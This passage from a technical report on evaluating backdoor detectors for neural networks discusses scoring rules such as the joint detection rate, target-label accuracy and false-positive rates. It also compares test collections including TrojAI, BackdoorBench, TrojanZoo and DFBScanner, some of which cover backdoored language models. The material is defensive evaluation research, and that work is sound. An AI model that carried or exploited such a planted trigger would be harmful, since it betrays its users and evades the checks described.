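The experiment is also weak evidence about false alarms. It used models from the eleventh round, in which only one of 108 clean models was misclassified by at least half of the detectors. In the fifth round, 36 of 252 were, and natural triggers might have caused more of the false alarms there. Elsewhere in the report, Reese and colleagues write that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. They propose measuring how vulnerable each clean model is and checking whether the most vulnerable ones cause the most false alarms, but leave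 that comparison to future work.

Evaluators could still base the false-positive rate on whether anyone planted a trigger, and separately report each reconstructed trigger's success rate on fresh images. If a detector flagged a model nobody had tampered with, and reconstructed a small trigger that worked nearly every time, the alarm would then count as wrong about tampering but right about the model's behaviour.

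Natural triggers can be hard to define for language models. If a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, adding "wonderful" may change its answer simply because the word is a sign of a positive review. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which adapts the method of Yang and colleagues to language models, recommends excluding words typical of the suspected target label from the search, since they can cause false detections. TrojAI's own study of natural triggers in language models compares how strongly clean and backdoored models attend to words deliberately planted as triggers, but it does not measure how often natural triggers cause false alarms.

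## How is naming the right target label scored?

A true-positive rate counts a backdoored model as detected even if the detector names the wrong target label. For many users, knowing the label matters almost as much as knowing whether the model is backdoored, because the label determines what they do next.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for finding out more than whether a model has a backdoor: mounting a successful defence and understanding the attacker's intentions. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger for every label, so a user who wants to weaken the backdoor by retraining the model has to know which trigger to use. If the attacker's target is 3 and the detector names 8, the user trains the model to ignore a pattern that leads to 8, and the planted trigger may still work. The target label is also a clue to the attacker's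 aim, since a trigger that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs is more alarming than one that makes it confuse two similar speed limits.

A wrong label can also mean that the detector has found something other than the planted backdoor. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) present a detector that searches for an effective trigger for each label, using only the model's outputs. They tested it on image classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. It named the right target for every backdoored model except among the handwritten-digit classifiers with patch triggers, where it was right for 94.4 percent. If they used the competition's test set, which had 125 such models, that is seven errors.

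In all of these errors, the detector named 8. Popovic and colleagues explain that a small alteration can easily give other digits the features of an 8. Some triggers in the competition were as large as 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, and a patch of that size can turn one digit into another. On clean digit classifiers, the patches found by the search were mostly in the centre of the image, where the digit is, and they also favoured 8. Under a verdict-only score, the seven models count as successes because they did have backdoors, but the detector had probably found a weakness that clean digit classifiers share. Its ROC-AUC was 0.9 for this group of models, compared with 1.0 for all the others.

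### From the verdict to the joint detection rate

Suppose a test set has P backdoored models. The detector flags F of them and names the right target label for R of those it flags. A verdict-only score is F/P, the true-positive rate. Label accuracy among flagged models is R/F. The joint detection rate is R/P, so a model counts as a success only if the detector flags it and also names its target. The three are related by

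R/P = (F/P) · (R/F),

or, in words,

joint detection rate = true-positive rate × label accuracy among flagged models.

Because F cancels, this is true of any detector that flags at least one backdoored model, even if flagging and naming are not independent.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In a hypothetical test, there are 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, each with ten labels. Detector A flags 5 clean models and 90 backdoored ones, and names the right label for 85 of the backdoored ones. Detector B flags every model and guesses the label at random. Detector C flags 5 clean models and 95 backdoored ones, and names the right label for 60 of the backdoored ones.

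| Detector | True-positive rate | Label accuracy among flagged | Joint detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 94% | 85% | 5% |
| B | 100% | about 10% | about 10% | 100% |
| C | 95% | 63% | 60% | 5% |

The detectors rank B, C, A by true-positive rate and A, C, B by joint detection rate. Most users would want the ranking by joint detection rate.

Label accuracy among flagged models ranks the detectors in the same order here, but a detector can inflate it by flagging few models. Suppose detector D flags only 10 of the backdoored models, names the right label for all of them and flags no clean ones. Its label accuracy is 100 percent, although it misses 90 percent of the backdoored models. Its joint detection rate is 10 percent, the same as B's. Only the false-positive rate shows that every model D flags is backdoored, whereas being flagged by B is no evidence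 of a backdoor.

To get a single number, an evaluator can count a detector as correct on a clean model if it does not flag the model, and on a backdoored model if it flags the model and names the right target label. Detector A is then correct on 180 of the 200 models (90 percent), C on 155 (78 percent) and B on about 10 (5 percent). Like ordinary accuracy, this figure depends on the mix of clean and backdoored models.

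An evaluator can also plot the joint detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, much like a ROC curve. Unlike a ROC curve, which always ends at 100 percent, the joint curve ends at the share of all backdoored models whose target the detector names correctly, about 10 percent for B.

A joint detection rate also needs a baseline. If K targets are equally common, a program that flags every model and guesses the target scores 1/K on average, which is 10 percent for ten labels and 2.3 percent for the 43 labels of a traffic-sign classifier. The baseline rises if some targets are more common than others in the test set. If every backdoor targeted label 8, a program that always answered "8" would score 100 percent, and a detector biased towards 8 would look better than it is. Mazeika and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing targets at random.

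### Separate scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mazeika and colleagues organised for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had separate tasks for the verdict, the target label and the trigger. In the detection task half of the networks had backdoors, and the score was ROC-AUC. In the label task every network had an all-to-one backdoor, and the score was the share of targets that an entrant named correctly. The trigger task also used only backdoored networks, all with rectangular patches. Entrants had to predict which pixels the patch covered, and the score was intersection over union (IoU):

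IoU = pixels in both the predicted and the true patch / pixels in either.

Suppose the true patch is four by four pixels and the predicted patch is the same size but one pixel too far right and one too low. The two squares share 9 pixels and together cover 23, so the IoU is 39 percent. A small error in position therefore lowers the score a lot. IoU also doesn't measure whether the predicted patch would activate the backdoor.

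Methods rank differently across the tasks in the results for two of the winning teams, Exness and HRI, and three existing detectors. Of the existing detectors, MNTD is a classifier trained on example models, and ABS looks for a few neurons that the backdoor has compromised.

| Method | Verdict (ROC-AUC) | Target label (accuracy) | Trigger (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | 0.9998 | 95.5% | 11.1% |
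| HRI | 0.995 | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| ABS | 0.629 | 41.6% | not tested |

Exness won the detection task but came third in the other two, both of which HRI won. MNTD and ABS were almost equally accurate at detection, but ABS was much better at naming the target label. Even MNTD named the label much more accurately than random guessing, which would be right about 5.8 percent of the time because a quarter of the networks came from each of four classification tasks, two with ten labels, one with 43 and one with 100. The organisers' rules in *Tracks* provide for a separate label accuracy for each classification task, which is useful because naming one label in 100 is harder than naming one in ten.

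The older detectors' low scores may be partly due to the organisers' code. In October 2022 amsqr (2022), a co-organiser, wrote on the *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum that the Neural Cleanse baseline was the organisers' own reimplementation and that they had adapted ABS to run on the competition's networks. They had not yet asked the inventors to check either version. The organisers also gave entrants 500 backdoored networks with known target labels to learn from, an advantage most defenders lack.

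Separate tasks show which part of the problem a method solves, so a team can demonstrate that its method names targets well even if it detects backdoors poorly. But the scores do not combine into a joint detection rate, the share of backdoored models that a method both flags and labels correctly. ROC-AUC is not a true-positive rate, and the label task used different networks and included no clean ones. Even if a detector had a true-positive rate T and a label accuracy L on the same backdoored models, the joint rate could lie anywhere from T + L − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of T and L. With T at 90 percent and L at 80 percent, the range is 70 to 80 percent. The joint rate will be near the top of the range if the detector tends to miss and mislabel the same models, as might happen when a backdoor is weak.

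Popovic and colleagues reused the competition's models and three tasks, and added a second measure of how closely the reconstructed trigger resembles the original. If their detector made only seven errors in a test set of 1,000 models, its overall label accuracy was 99.3 percent, slightly above HRI's. The detector had no example models to learn from, but its user must specify the general type of trigger to search for, such as a patch or a pattern blended over the image.

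### When a detector flags every clean model

A real detector can resemble B on clean models and still get a perfect joint detection rate on some attacks. BTI-DBF, a trigger-inversion method that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, picks as the target the label that the model predicts most often during the test. Some label always comes first, so the published method always reports a backdoor. Yang and colleagues therefore added a threshold on that label's share of the predictions. Their lenient version flags a model if the share exceeds 1/K, where K is the number of labels. Their strict version sets the threshold at 1, the largest share possible.

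Yang and colleagues scored both versions by the joint rule, which they call "detection accuracy". The figures below are for all-to-one backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, with five runs on each of ten models. The last row is their own detector, maximum-margin detection with class subspace orthogonalization.

| Detector | Clean runs passed | Small patch | Faint chessboard | One pixel | Blended patch |
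|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF, lenient | 0% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF, strict | 40% | 12% | 60% | 76% | 48% |
| Maximum margin with orthogonalization | 96% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the three right-hand columns, lenient BTI-DBF ties with a detector that has a false-positive rate of 4 percent. But lenient BTI-DBF has a false-positive rate of 100 percent, which makes it useless for detecting backdoors. Without the clean column, the two detectors would look equally good on these attacks.

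The lenient threshold fails because the shares of ten labels add up to 1, so the largest share is always at least one tenth. It equals one tenth only if the predictions are perfectly even, so almost every model should exceed the threshold. On traffic signs, the lenient version again flagged every clean run. On a 40-label subset of TinyImageNet, however, it left 68 percent of clean runs unflagged, which seems inconsistent with the rule as Yang and colleagues describe it.

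The strict threshold lowers the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 60 percent, but it also lowers the joint rate for the small patch from 72 to 12 percent. No stricter setting is possible, because a share cannot exceed 1. On traffic signs, even the strict threshold flagged every clean run. The winning label's share often does not separate clean models from backdoored ones, so choosing a better threshold would not fully solve the problem.

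If the lenient version flags practically everything, its joint detection rate is just its label accuracy. On that reading, BTI-DBF identified the target in every run for three of the attacks and in 72 percent of runs for the small patch. For two other attacks it was right in only 4 and 6 percent of runs, no better than guessing among ten labels. The same reasoning applies to the 100 percent detection accuracy that, according to Yang and colleagues, the original BTI-DBF paper reported for patch triggers at a higher poisoning rate. A method that always reports a backdoor catches every backdoored model, so the figure is meaningful only as a measure of label accuracy.

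### Several targets, or pairs of labels

If a model has more than one target label, a detector can be partly right. Let T be the set of true targets and S the set of labels the detector reports. Then

precision = number of labels in both S and T / number of labels in S

recall = number of labels in both S and T / number of labels in T.

On one face classifier, Neural Cleanse flagged the true target label and 23 other labels. Its recall was 100 percent, but its precision was only 1/24, or about 4 percent. A user who wanted to repair only the true target would have to pick it out of 24 candidates. Recall is undefined for clean models because they have no true targets, so the table also needs a false-positive rate for them.

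Xiang and colleagues used a stricter rule for their two-label tasks, in which each label gets its own expected-transferability test. They counted a success only if the detector found the attack and all its targets. Both labels were targets in six of their ten groups of backdoored models. With additive triggers, the detector found both in 18 of 20 models based on CIFAR-100 and 16 of 20 based on STL-10, another photograph collection. Finding only one of the two targets counts as a failure, the same as finding neither. A detector that reported both labels for every model would score 100 percent in these six groups, so the results on clean models are again essential. When it searched for additive triggers, the detector reported no attack in any of the 40 clean models based on the same two collections.

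An all-or-nothing rule is harder to satisfy when a model has more targets. A detector that finds each target with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, finds every target in a three-target model only 73 percent of the time. Precision and recall better reflect partial success, but the all-or-nothing rule is closer to what a user needs before trusting a repaired model.

The same paper reports scores that look similar but measure different things. Its ROC curves compare target labels with non-target labels, so each test example is a label, and a model with two labels contributes two examples. The area under such a curve is the probability that a target label outranks a non-target label, not that a backdoored model outranks a clean one. For ten-label models with up to three targets, Xiang and colleagues report only the highest transferability of any label. A value above ½ shows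 that the detector would flag the model, but not how many of the target labels it would find.

For one-to-one and all-to-all backdoors, a list of targets leaves out the source labels. An all-to-all backdoor on ten digits has every digit as a target, so a detector could correctly list all ten without showing which source label goes with which target. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) therefore defines a backdoor as a set of ordered pairs of source and target labels. All pairs share one trigger, and no source label appears twice, because the trigger can't send the same image to two labels. With ten labels, at most ten of the 90 possible pairs can belong to the backdoor. The detector has to infer the whole set, and the user can then retrain the model on those pairs.

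Precision and recall can also be computed over pairs of source and target labels. If the backdoor has ten pairs and the detector reports eight, six of them correct, its precision is 75 percent and its recall 60 percent. The design of some detectors limits their recall. For all-to-all backdoors, Popovic and colleagues run the search on images of one source label at a time and keep only the pair with the most effective trigger. Finding one correct pair out of ten gives a recall of 10 percent, even if the verdict on the model is right. They report only ROC-AUC for these backdoors, and it is perfect.

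The *UMD* detector identifies the backdoor's label pairs as part of deciding whether a model is backdoored. It first reconstructs a trigger for every ordered pair, then tests how well each trigger transfers to other pairs. To test whether the trigger for 3 to 4 also works for 7 to 8, for example, it applies that trigger to images labelled 7 and records how often the model predicts 8. If both pairs belong to the same backdoor, the trigger should work on both. The detector selects a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and poorly outside it, then tests whether the group's triggers are unusually small. This reduces false alarms from natural triggers in clean models, which Xiang and colleagues call intrinsic backdoors. They prove that, in ideal cases, a trigger from one backdoor pair transfers to another backdoor pair at least as well as to a pair outside the backdoor.

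Pair scores also depend on what counts as a true pair. Counting only the attacker's intended pairs leaves out collateral damage, which Yang and colleagues measured as the share of triggered images from unintended source labels that the model sends to the target. That share was 54 percent for a patch meant to affect one source label in CIFAR-10, and 99 percent for a patch meant to affect seven source labels in a 43-label traffic-sign classifier, so the second backdoor was all-to-one in practice. A detector that reported all 42 possible sources for it would have a precision of 17 percent against the seven intended pairs, although nearly every pair it reported would be real. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the trigger's success rate for every source label and counting each pair above a stated threshold as true.

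### Detectors that name no label

Some detectors, such as *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), aim only to decide whether a model has a backdoor. *BARBIE*'s evaluation uses the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and F1. For every ordered pair of labels, the detector measures how much of one label's typical internal representation it must mix into the other's before the model's output switches. It flags the model if statistics computed from these measurements fall outside the range found in clean models.

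Picking the label with the most extreme score can identify the source label instead of the target. In Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, the target label had an unusually high average score when the backdoor worked on all source labels. When it worked on only one, the source label had an unusually low average. When triggers differed from image to image, the target label had the low average, so a low average can indicate either label, depending on the attack.

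A fair table should leave the label columns blank for a detector that gives only a verdict, and compare it with others on the verdict alone. A zero would suggest that it named the wrong labels, and putting its true-positive rate in the joint column would give it credit for labels it never named. For example, a verdict-only detector that catches 90 percent of backdoored models would look better in that column than detector A, whose joint rate is 85 percent, even though A also catches 90 percent and usually names the target.

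A user who needs the label can run a second method on the models that the first one flags. The joint detection rate is then the first method's true-positive rate multiplied by the second's label accuracy on the backdoored models flagged. If these are 95 and 80 percent, the joint rate is 76 percent. BTI-DBF may be better suited to naming the target than to detecting backdoors, at least for the trigger types whose target it named reliably. However, it would also name a target for every clean model that the first method flagged by mistake.

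## Which collections of models are detectors tested on?

Researchers usually train the models for a detector test themselves, because they need to know which ones have a backdoor. How they train the models can make the test easy or hard. For instance, if they used a higher learning rate for the backdoored models, a detector could score perfectly by detecting the effects of the learning rate instead of the backdoor.

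### Building a test set

Clean and backdoored models both have to classify ordinary inputs well. Reese and colleagues describe errors on these inputs as a significant source of confusion in detection. A badly trained network that often mistakes one traffic sign for another behaves much like a network with a backdoor, so a detector may flag it even though nobody planted a trigger. TrojAI's evaluators therefore set accuracy criteria for the models they released. They also made the models as resistant as they reasonably could to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, whether or not it has a backdoor. This makes planted triggers easier to distinguish from ordinary weaknesses. False alarms were still a major problem throughout the programme, and teams had to write filters to remove them.

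Backdoored models also need their attack success rate checked. If the trigger rarely works, the model is close to clean, but labeling it clean still counts as a miss for the detector. Including only models with a high success rate avoids this problem, but it also excludes the weak backdoors that detectors are most likely to miss.

Because of the checks, evaluators train many models they never use. TrojAI's final report lists 28,235 leftover models, compared with 19,264 in the datasets. Some leftovers failed the accuracy criteria, and others were surplus from planting triggers in bulk. More than half of the leftovers came from one round on classifying text sentiment.

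A collection of models should also let researchers identify what makes detection difficult. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of patch backdoors in one architecture and 60 percent of blended backdoors in another. Either the trigger or the architecture could explain the gap. To separate their effects, researchers have to plant both types of trigger in both architectures, so they can change one factor while holding the other fixed. Each factor they add multiplies the number of models they need.

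Finally, the evaluators should keep secret which test models have backdoors, so that researchers have to set the detection threshold before seeing the results. A researcher who knows which models have backdoors can adjust the threshold until the results look good, perhaps without meaning to.

### TrojAI

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and the contracted research teams began work in 2020. The programme at first aimed only to detect backdoors, but in 2022 IARPA extended it to cover removing them and to include more kinds of AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors and ran a public leaderboard.

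In most detection rounds, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, which teams used to develop their detectors, and withheld the test set, which determined the official results. They also withheld a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test set. This was a risk because a team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and keep whichever changes raised its score.

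Repeated submissions can inflate a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent and with errors unrelated to those of the others. On a test set of 240 models, the best version would be expected to score about 85 percent by luck. A holdout set would reveal this, because the same version would probably score about 80 percent there.

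NIST ran the detectors on its own hardware and did not give teams the test models. Teams packaged each detector in a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. Each run used a virtual machine with ten processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and one graphics processor. The machine had no network access during the run, so the detector could not fetch outside data. Teams could first check their containers for software errors on a separate server, which had a short time limit and a few models from the training set.

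NIST ran the teams' detectors in sealed containers instead of sending out the test models and asking for answers. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme wanted automatic detectors, and that sending out the models would have allowed people to inspect them by hand. A drawback of sealed runs was that research code often needs its author nearby to fix problems. For official results, the container also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new collection of similar models, so that others could use it after the round.

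The 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored, take up 3,258.6 gigabytes. Adding up the datasets by type gives these totals:

| Type of model | Datasets | Models | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, before large language models | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Cyber security | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
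| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |

Large language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, make up 1 percent of the collection but take up a quarter of its storage. Some of the cyber and reinforcement-learning models have just a few small layers. An average over all the rounds would therefore be a poor measure of how well a detector works on large models.

For the early image rounds, the evaluators made artificial images by placing a traffic sign on a street scene and adding a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later polygons also had textures. Some models had as many as four triggers, each with its own source and target labels. In other models, the trigger worked only in a certain part of the image or only in a certain colour. To ensure that a trigger affected only its source label, the evaluators also put it on training images with other labels and left those labels correct. A few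 triggers changed the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter. These triggers are a useful test of trigger inversion because many inversion methods look for a compact patch.

Some other tasks have no target label in the usual sense. An object detector draws boxes around objects in a picture, and a trigger could make it delete a box, move one or add a false one. In text models, the triggers were words or short phrases, and the tasks included picking out names and answering questions. One cyber task was to identify which packer, a tool that compresses or disguises programs, had been used on a piece of malware. Reinforcement-learning models choose actions in a simulated environment, so a backdoor changes which actions they choose.

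The TrojAI evaluators left out backdoors that depend on an altered architecture, reasoning that a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published one and ask about any difference. A high TrojAI score is therefore evidence that a detector can find backdoors hidden in the weights, but the buyer still has to check the architecture.

The number of training models fell sharply over the programme. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000. The evaluators released 1,656 training models for sentiment classification in March 2021 but only 48 in April, although the test sets were about the same size. A language-model round in 2024 had 12, and a round on repairing language models had two, one clean and one backdoored. The decline was not steady, since a round on network traffic in March 2024 had 384, up from 48 in February.

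Reese and colleagues say the cuts were meant to encourage more general detectors and to imitate a defender who has few examples. The cuts also changed what the rounds measured. A team with 1,000 training models can train a classifier to recognise the statistical traces of that round's backdoors, while a team with two has to bring a method that already works and use the examples only to adjust it. This makes a detector's scores from 2020 and 2024 hard to compare, even apart from the programme's change of main metric.

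### Training from scratch or from a common parent

Evaluators can train every model from random starting weights or fine-tune copies of one existing model. TrojAI's evaluators used fine-tuning for both object detection and large language models. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it makes backdoors easier to detect by analyzing the weights.

Let W₀ be the parent's weights. A clean copy has weights W₀ + C, where C is the change from ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoored copy has weights W₀ + C′ + B, where C′ is a similar ordinary change and B is the change due to the backdoor. A defender who has the parent can subtract W₀ and compare C with C′ + B, which leaves much less to obscure B.

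Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the parent model, ordinary fine-tuning typically moves it by 0.01, and the backdoor moves it by 0.05. Once the defender subtracts the parent's weights, the backdoor's effect is five times the usual change. If the models had been trained from scratch, the standard deviation of that weight across clean models might be 0.3. The backdoor's shift of 0.05 would then be a sixth of a standard deviation, and the defender would have to combine many such weights to detect it.

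Models trained from scratch are also difficult to compare because the hidden units of a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can do the same computation with their units arranged differently. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible arrangements. The weight in row 3 of one network may therefore be unrelated to the weight in row 3 of another. Some detectors sort the weights before comparing them, which removes the arbitrary order but also discards information about which weights belong together. Copies of one parent mostly keep its arrangement, so detectors can compare their weights directly.

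Trigger inversion depends less on whether models are trained from scratch or fine-tuned, because it searches for an input that changes the model's behaviour and does not need to match weights between models. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion was better suited to models trained from scratch and weight analysis to fine-tuned ones. A benchmark that uses only one kind of model can therefore favour one family of detectors.

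Whether fine-tuned test models are realistic depends on the user. TrojAI's evaluators had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A user who knows the original model can subtract its weights, as in the benchmark. A company that buys a model trained specially for it has no original to subtract, so results from fine-tuned collections may be too optimistic in its case.

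### TrojanZoo

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source platform for testing attacks and defences against each other on image classifiers. The paper contrasts the platform with TrojAI, which tests detectors on a fixed set of backdoors. In TrojanZoo, a researcher can choose an attack, test a defence against it and then design a new attack to defeat that defence. But the researcher also knows which models have backdoors and how they were made, so the platform does not prevent tuning a detector to the test models.

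The first version of *TROJANZOO*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a platform with 12 attacks and 15 defences, and a version from February 2022 describes 8 attacks and 14 defences. Only five of the original 15 defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, inspect a model to decide whether it has a backdoor. Five others screen individual inputs for triggers, three alter every input to try to disrupt any trigger, and two repair the model without first checking whether it has a backdoor.

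Both versions have ten measures of a defence's performance, including a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. Pang and colleagues define the first as the share of triggered images that a screening method flags and the second as the share of clean images it flags, so neither measures how often a detector recognises a backdoored model.

The measures for model inspection are the anomaly index, the size of the reconstructed trigger, its overlap with the real trigger and the running time. The overlap is the intersection over union used in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The ten measures include neither the share of clean models flagged nor the share of target labels named correctly.

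An average anomaly index is a poor substitute for a detection rate. Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack in each setting and averaged the results. An average index of 3 could mean that all ten models have an index of 3, so a threshold of 2 would catch them all, or that five have an index of 5 and five have an index of 1, so the same threshold would catch only half. The average also doesn't show how high the index would be for clean models.

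The experiments used three architectures and datasets with 10 to 100 labels. Pang and colleagues also timed the defences, and the five model-inspection methods took between 46 seconds and 70 minutes per model.

### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a larger platform, with 20 attacks, 32 defences, four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates. It reports results for 11,492 pairs of attack and defence, counting each setting separately. The number of models is much smaller, because many defences can be run on the same model. With one model for each combination of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate, there are at most 1,600 backdoored models. Applying all 32 defences to each would give 51,200 pairs, of which the published results cover about a fifth.

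Very few of the pairs test detection. Wu and colleagues classify the 32 defences by what they do, and mark only two, Neural Cleanse and AVEA, as detecting whether a model has a backdoor. Most of the rest repair a model, find altered training examples or screen inputs. The classification also lists what a defence can produce, which is either a secure model or a clean dataset, and has no category for a verdict on the model. Their review of post-training defences covers only methods that remove a backdoor.

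The scores reflect this emphasis. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* by Wu, Chen and colleagues, which accompanies the first version of the benchmark from 2022, uses three: accuracy on clean images, the attack success rate after the defence, and the share of triggered images that the repaired model assigns to their correct labels. A method can do well on all three without deciding whether the model had a backdoor.

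BackdoorBench scores even Neural Cleanse on the repaired model, although the method first looks for a backdoor and repairs the model only if it finds one. When Wu and colleagues ran it with five random seeds, they found the detection step very unstable. The attack success rate fell sharply when the method detected the backdoor and stayed high when it did not. Suppose the rate is 95 percent before repair and 5 percent after a successful one. If Neural Cleanse detects the backdoor in three of five runs, the average is 41 percent. A reader who sees only that average might think the repair is only partly effective, when it works well but the detection often fails.

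Another limitation for detector tests is that every backdoor in the standard setting in 2022 targeted label 0. This makes any detector biased towards that label look better than it is, and testers cannot use such a collection to find out whether some targets are harder to find than others.

Wu and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across experiments. They used the values recommended in the original paper or, if there were none, looked for values that roughly reproduced its published results under the same conditions. They argue that searching for the best values in every experiment would take a lot of computation and would also be misleading, because a user facing an unknown attack could not do the same. Fixed settings make the comparison more realistic, but they can penalise a method whose recommended settings suit only the datasets in its own paper.

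BackdoorBench may be most valuable to detection research as a source of models. Researchers can download the models from its experiments or use its code to train new ones, then score detectors by any rule they choose.

### The DFBScanner collection

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used BackdoorBench to build one of the largest collections made specifically for detection. They built it to test DFBScanner, their detector, which analyzes only the weights of a network's final layer. The collection has 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean image classifiers in 12 architectures, from a small network with two convolutional blocks to a vision transformer.

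The main part consists of 4,320 all-to-one backdoors, and its size follows from the way Yu and colleagues combined the factors:

| Dataset | Labels | Target labels used | Attacks | Architectures | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 600 | 126 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 43 | 10 | 6 | 2,580 | 150 |
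| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 200 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 1,120 | 84 |

The number of backdoored models in each row is the product of the three columns before it. Yu and colleagues used every label as a target on the first three datasets because some labels have more training images than others, which could affect the final layer's weights. Using every label corrects the main weakness of a benchmark with one fixed target.

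The remaining 804 models are more varied. Of these, 120 have all-to-all backdoors, 360 have other patch designs, 40 have backdoors that an attacker inserts by flipping bits in a finished model, and 284 come from attacks meant to be harder to detect. Yu and colleagues designed 240 of those 284 to evade DFBScanner.

The design gives some datasets far more weight than others. Traffic signs account for 60 percent of the main part, because that dataset has 43 labels and each served as a target. A detector that missed every backdoor in CIFAR-10 but caught all the others would still have a true-positive rate of 86 percent. Results for each dataset are therefore more informative than the combined result.

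The backdoors are also fairly strong. Yu and colleagues altered 10 percent of the training images, and most of the models have an attack success rate above 90 percent. A detector with a high detection rate on this collection may still miss backdoors like the CIFAR-10 patch of Yang and colleagues, which required altering only 0.1 percent of the training images.

Yu and colleagues chose DFBScanner's settings using a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which they trained with the first and last label of each dataset as targets. They also adjusted the rival detectors' thresholds on these models, which makes the comparison fairer. But DFBScanner was tuned on many models from the same datasets as the test models, and its developers also built the test. TrojAI's entrants had a much harder task when they had two training models and no access to the answers.

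Yu and colleagues compared DFBScanner with slower detectors on a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. DFBScanner's best version flagged 2 of these clean models, a false-positive rate of 0.95 percent, which is the figure in the paper's summary. It flagged 16 of the full set of 382 clean models, or 4.19 percent. If the settings were the same in both tests, 14 of the 16 false alarms were among the 172 clean models outside the subset. A randomly chosen subset would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times, so the settings may have differed. Either way, the larger test is better evidence of the false-positive rate.

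DFBScanner also outputs a target label for each model it flags, but the main comparison reports only true-positive rates, false-positive rates and running times. The comparison includes BARBIE, which outputs only whether a model is backdoored.

### What 183 papers used

Researchers rarely test detectors on large collections of models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys 183 papers on backdoor defences to find out how researchers test them. It covers every such paper from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two influential papers from elsewhere. It records each paper's datasets, architectures, attacks and metrics, what the defender was assumed to know, and whether the code was public.

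According to the survey, over 73 percent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both have ten labels and tiny images. Only about 20 percent were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 labels and over a million photographs. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73 percent used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets. The 73 percent probably includes defences that were also tested on other datasets.

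Only about 5 percent of the papers reported running time. Most papers also did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor, although more have done so in recent years. A detector paper that left this out would have no false-positive rate to report.

The attacks were often old. The two most common, BadNets and blended triggers, date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. About 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it.

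These percentages cover all kinds of backdoor defence, not only detectors. About 60 percent of the defences act after training, and these include methods that repair a model as well as methods that detect a backdoor. Others clean the training data or change the training process. The share of detector papers that report running time, for example, could therefore be higher or lower than the 5 percent found for defences overall. The survey also leaves out journals and smaller conferences, where some detectors have appeared.

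Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations, several of which apply directly to detectors. They recommend that researchers publish their code, choose varied datasets and architectures instead of just adding more, and include both simple and difficult attacks. They also recommend repeating each experiment and reporting how much the results vary, comparing running times on identical hardware, and testing the defence on models without a backdoor. They describe this last test as measuring accuracy on clean inputs, which suits methods that repair a model. A detector leaves the model unchanged, so the corresponding test is to measure how many clean models it flags.

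Abad and colleagues' own experiments help explain why so many papers use small datasets. They tested 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and the 2,798 successful runs they counted took more than 170 days of computing time. Some ImageNet-1K runs hit a 10- or 24-hour limit before finishing, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. For their separate test of detectors, they poisoned only ten models. They propose a public list of standard results, so that researchers can compare a new defence with older ones without repeating all the experiments.

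### The collections compared

The entries for TrojanZoo describe the experiments in the first version of the paper. BackdoorBench has measured repair far more than detection, so its number of models doesn't indicate how many were used to test detectors.

| Collection | Models | Labels | Architectures | Hidden test set | Target label scored | Time recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | 19,264 | Varies by task | Many, with up to 9 billion parameters | Yes | No | Yes, in at least one repair round |
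| TrojanZoo | 10 backdoored per attack and setting | 10 to 100 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| BackdoorBench | Up to 1,600 backdoored | 10 to 200 | 4 | No | No | Formulas for the cost of each method |
| DFBScanner collection | 5,124 backdoored, 382 clean | 10 to 200 | 12 | No | Not in the main comparison | Yes |

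## Do detectors keep their rank across attacks, datasets and architectures?

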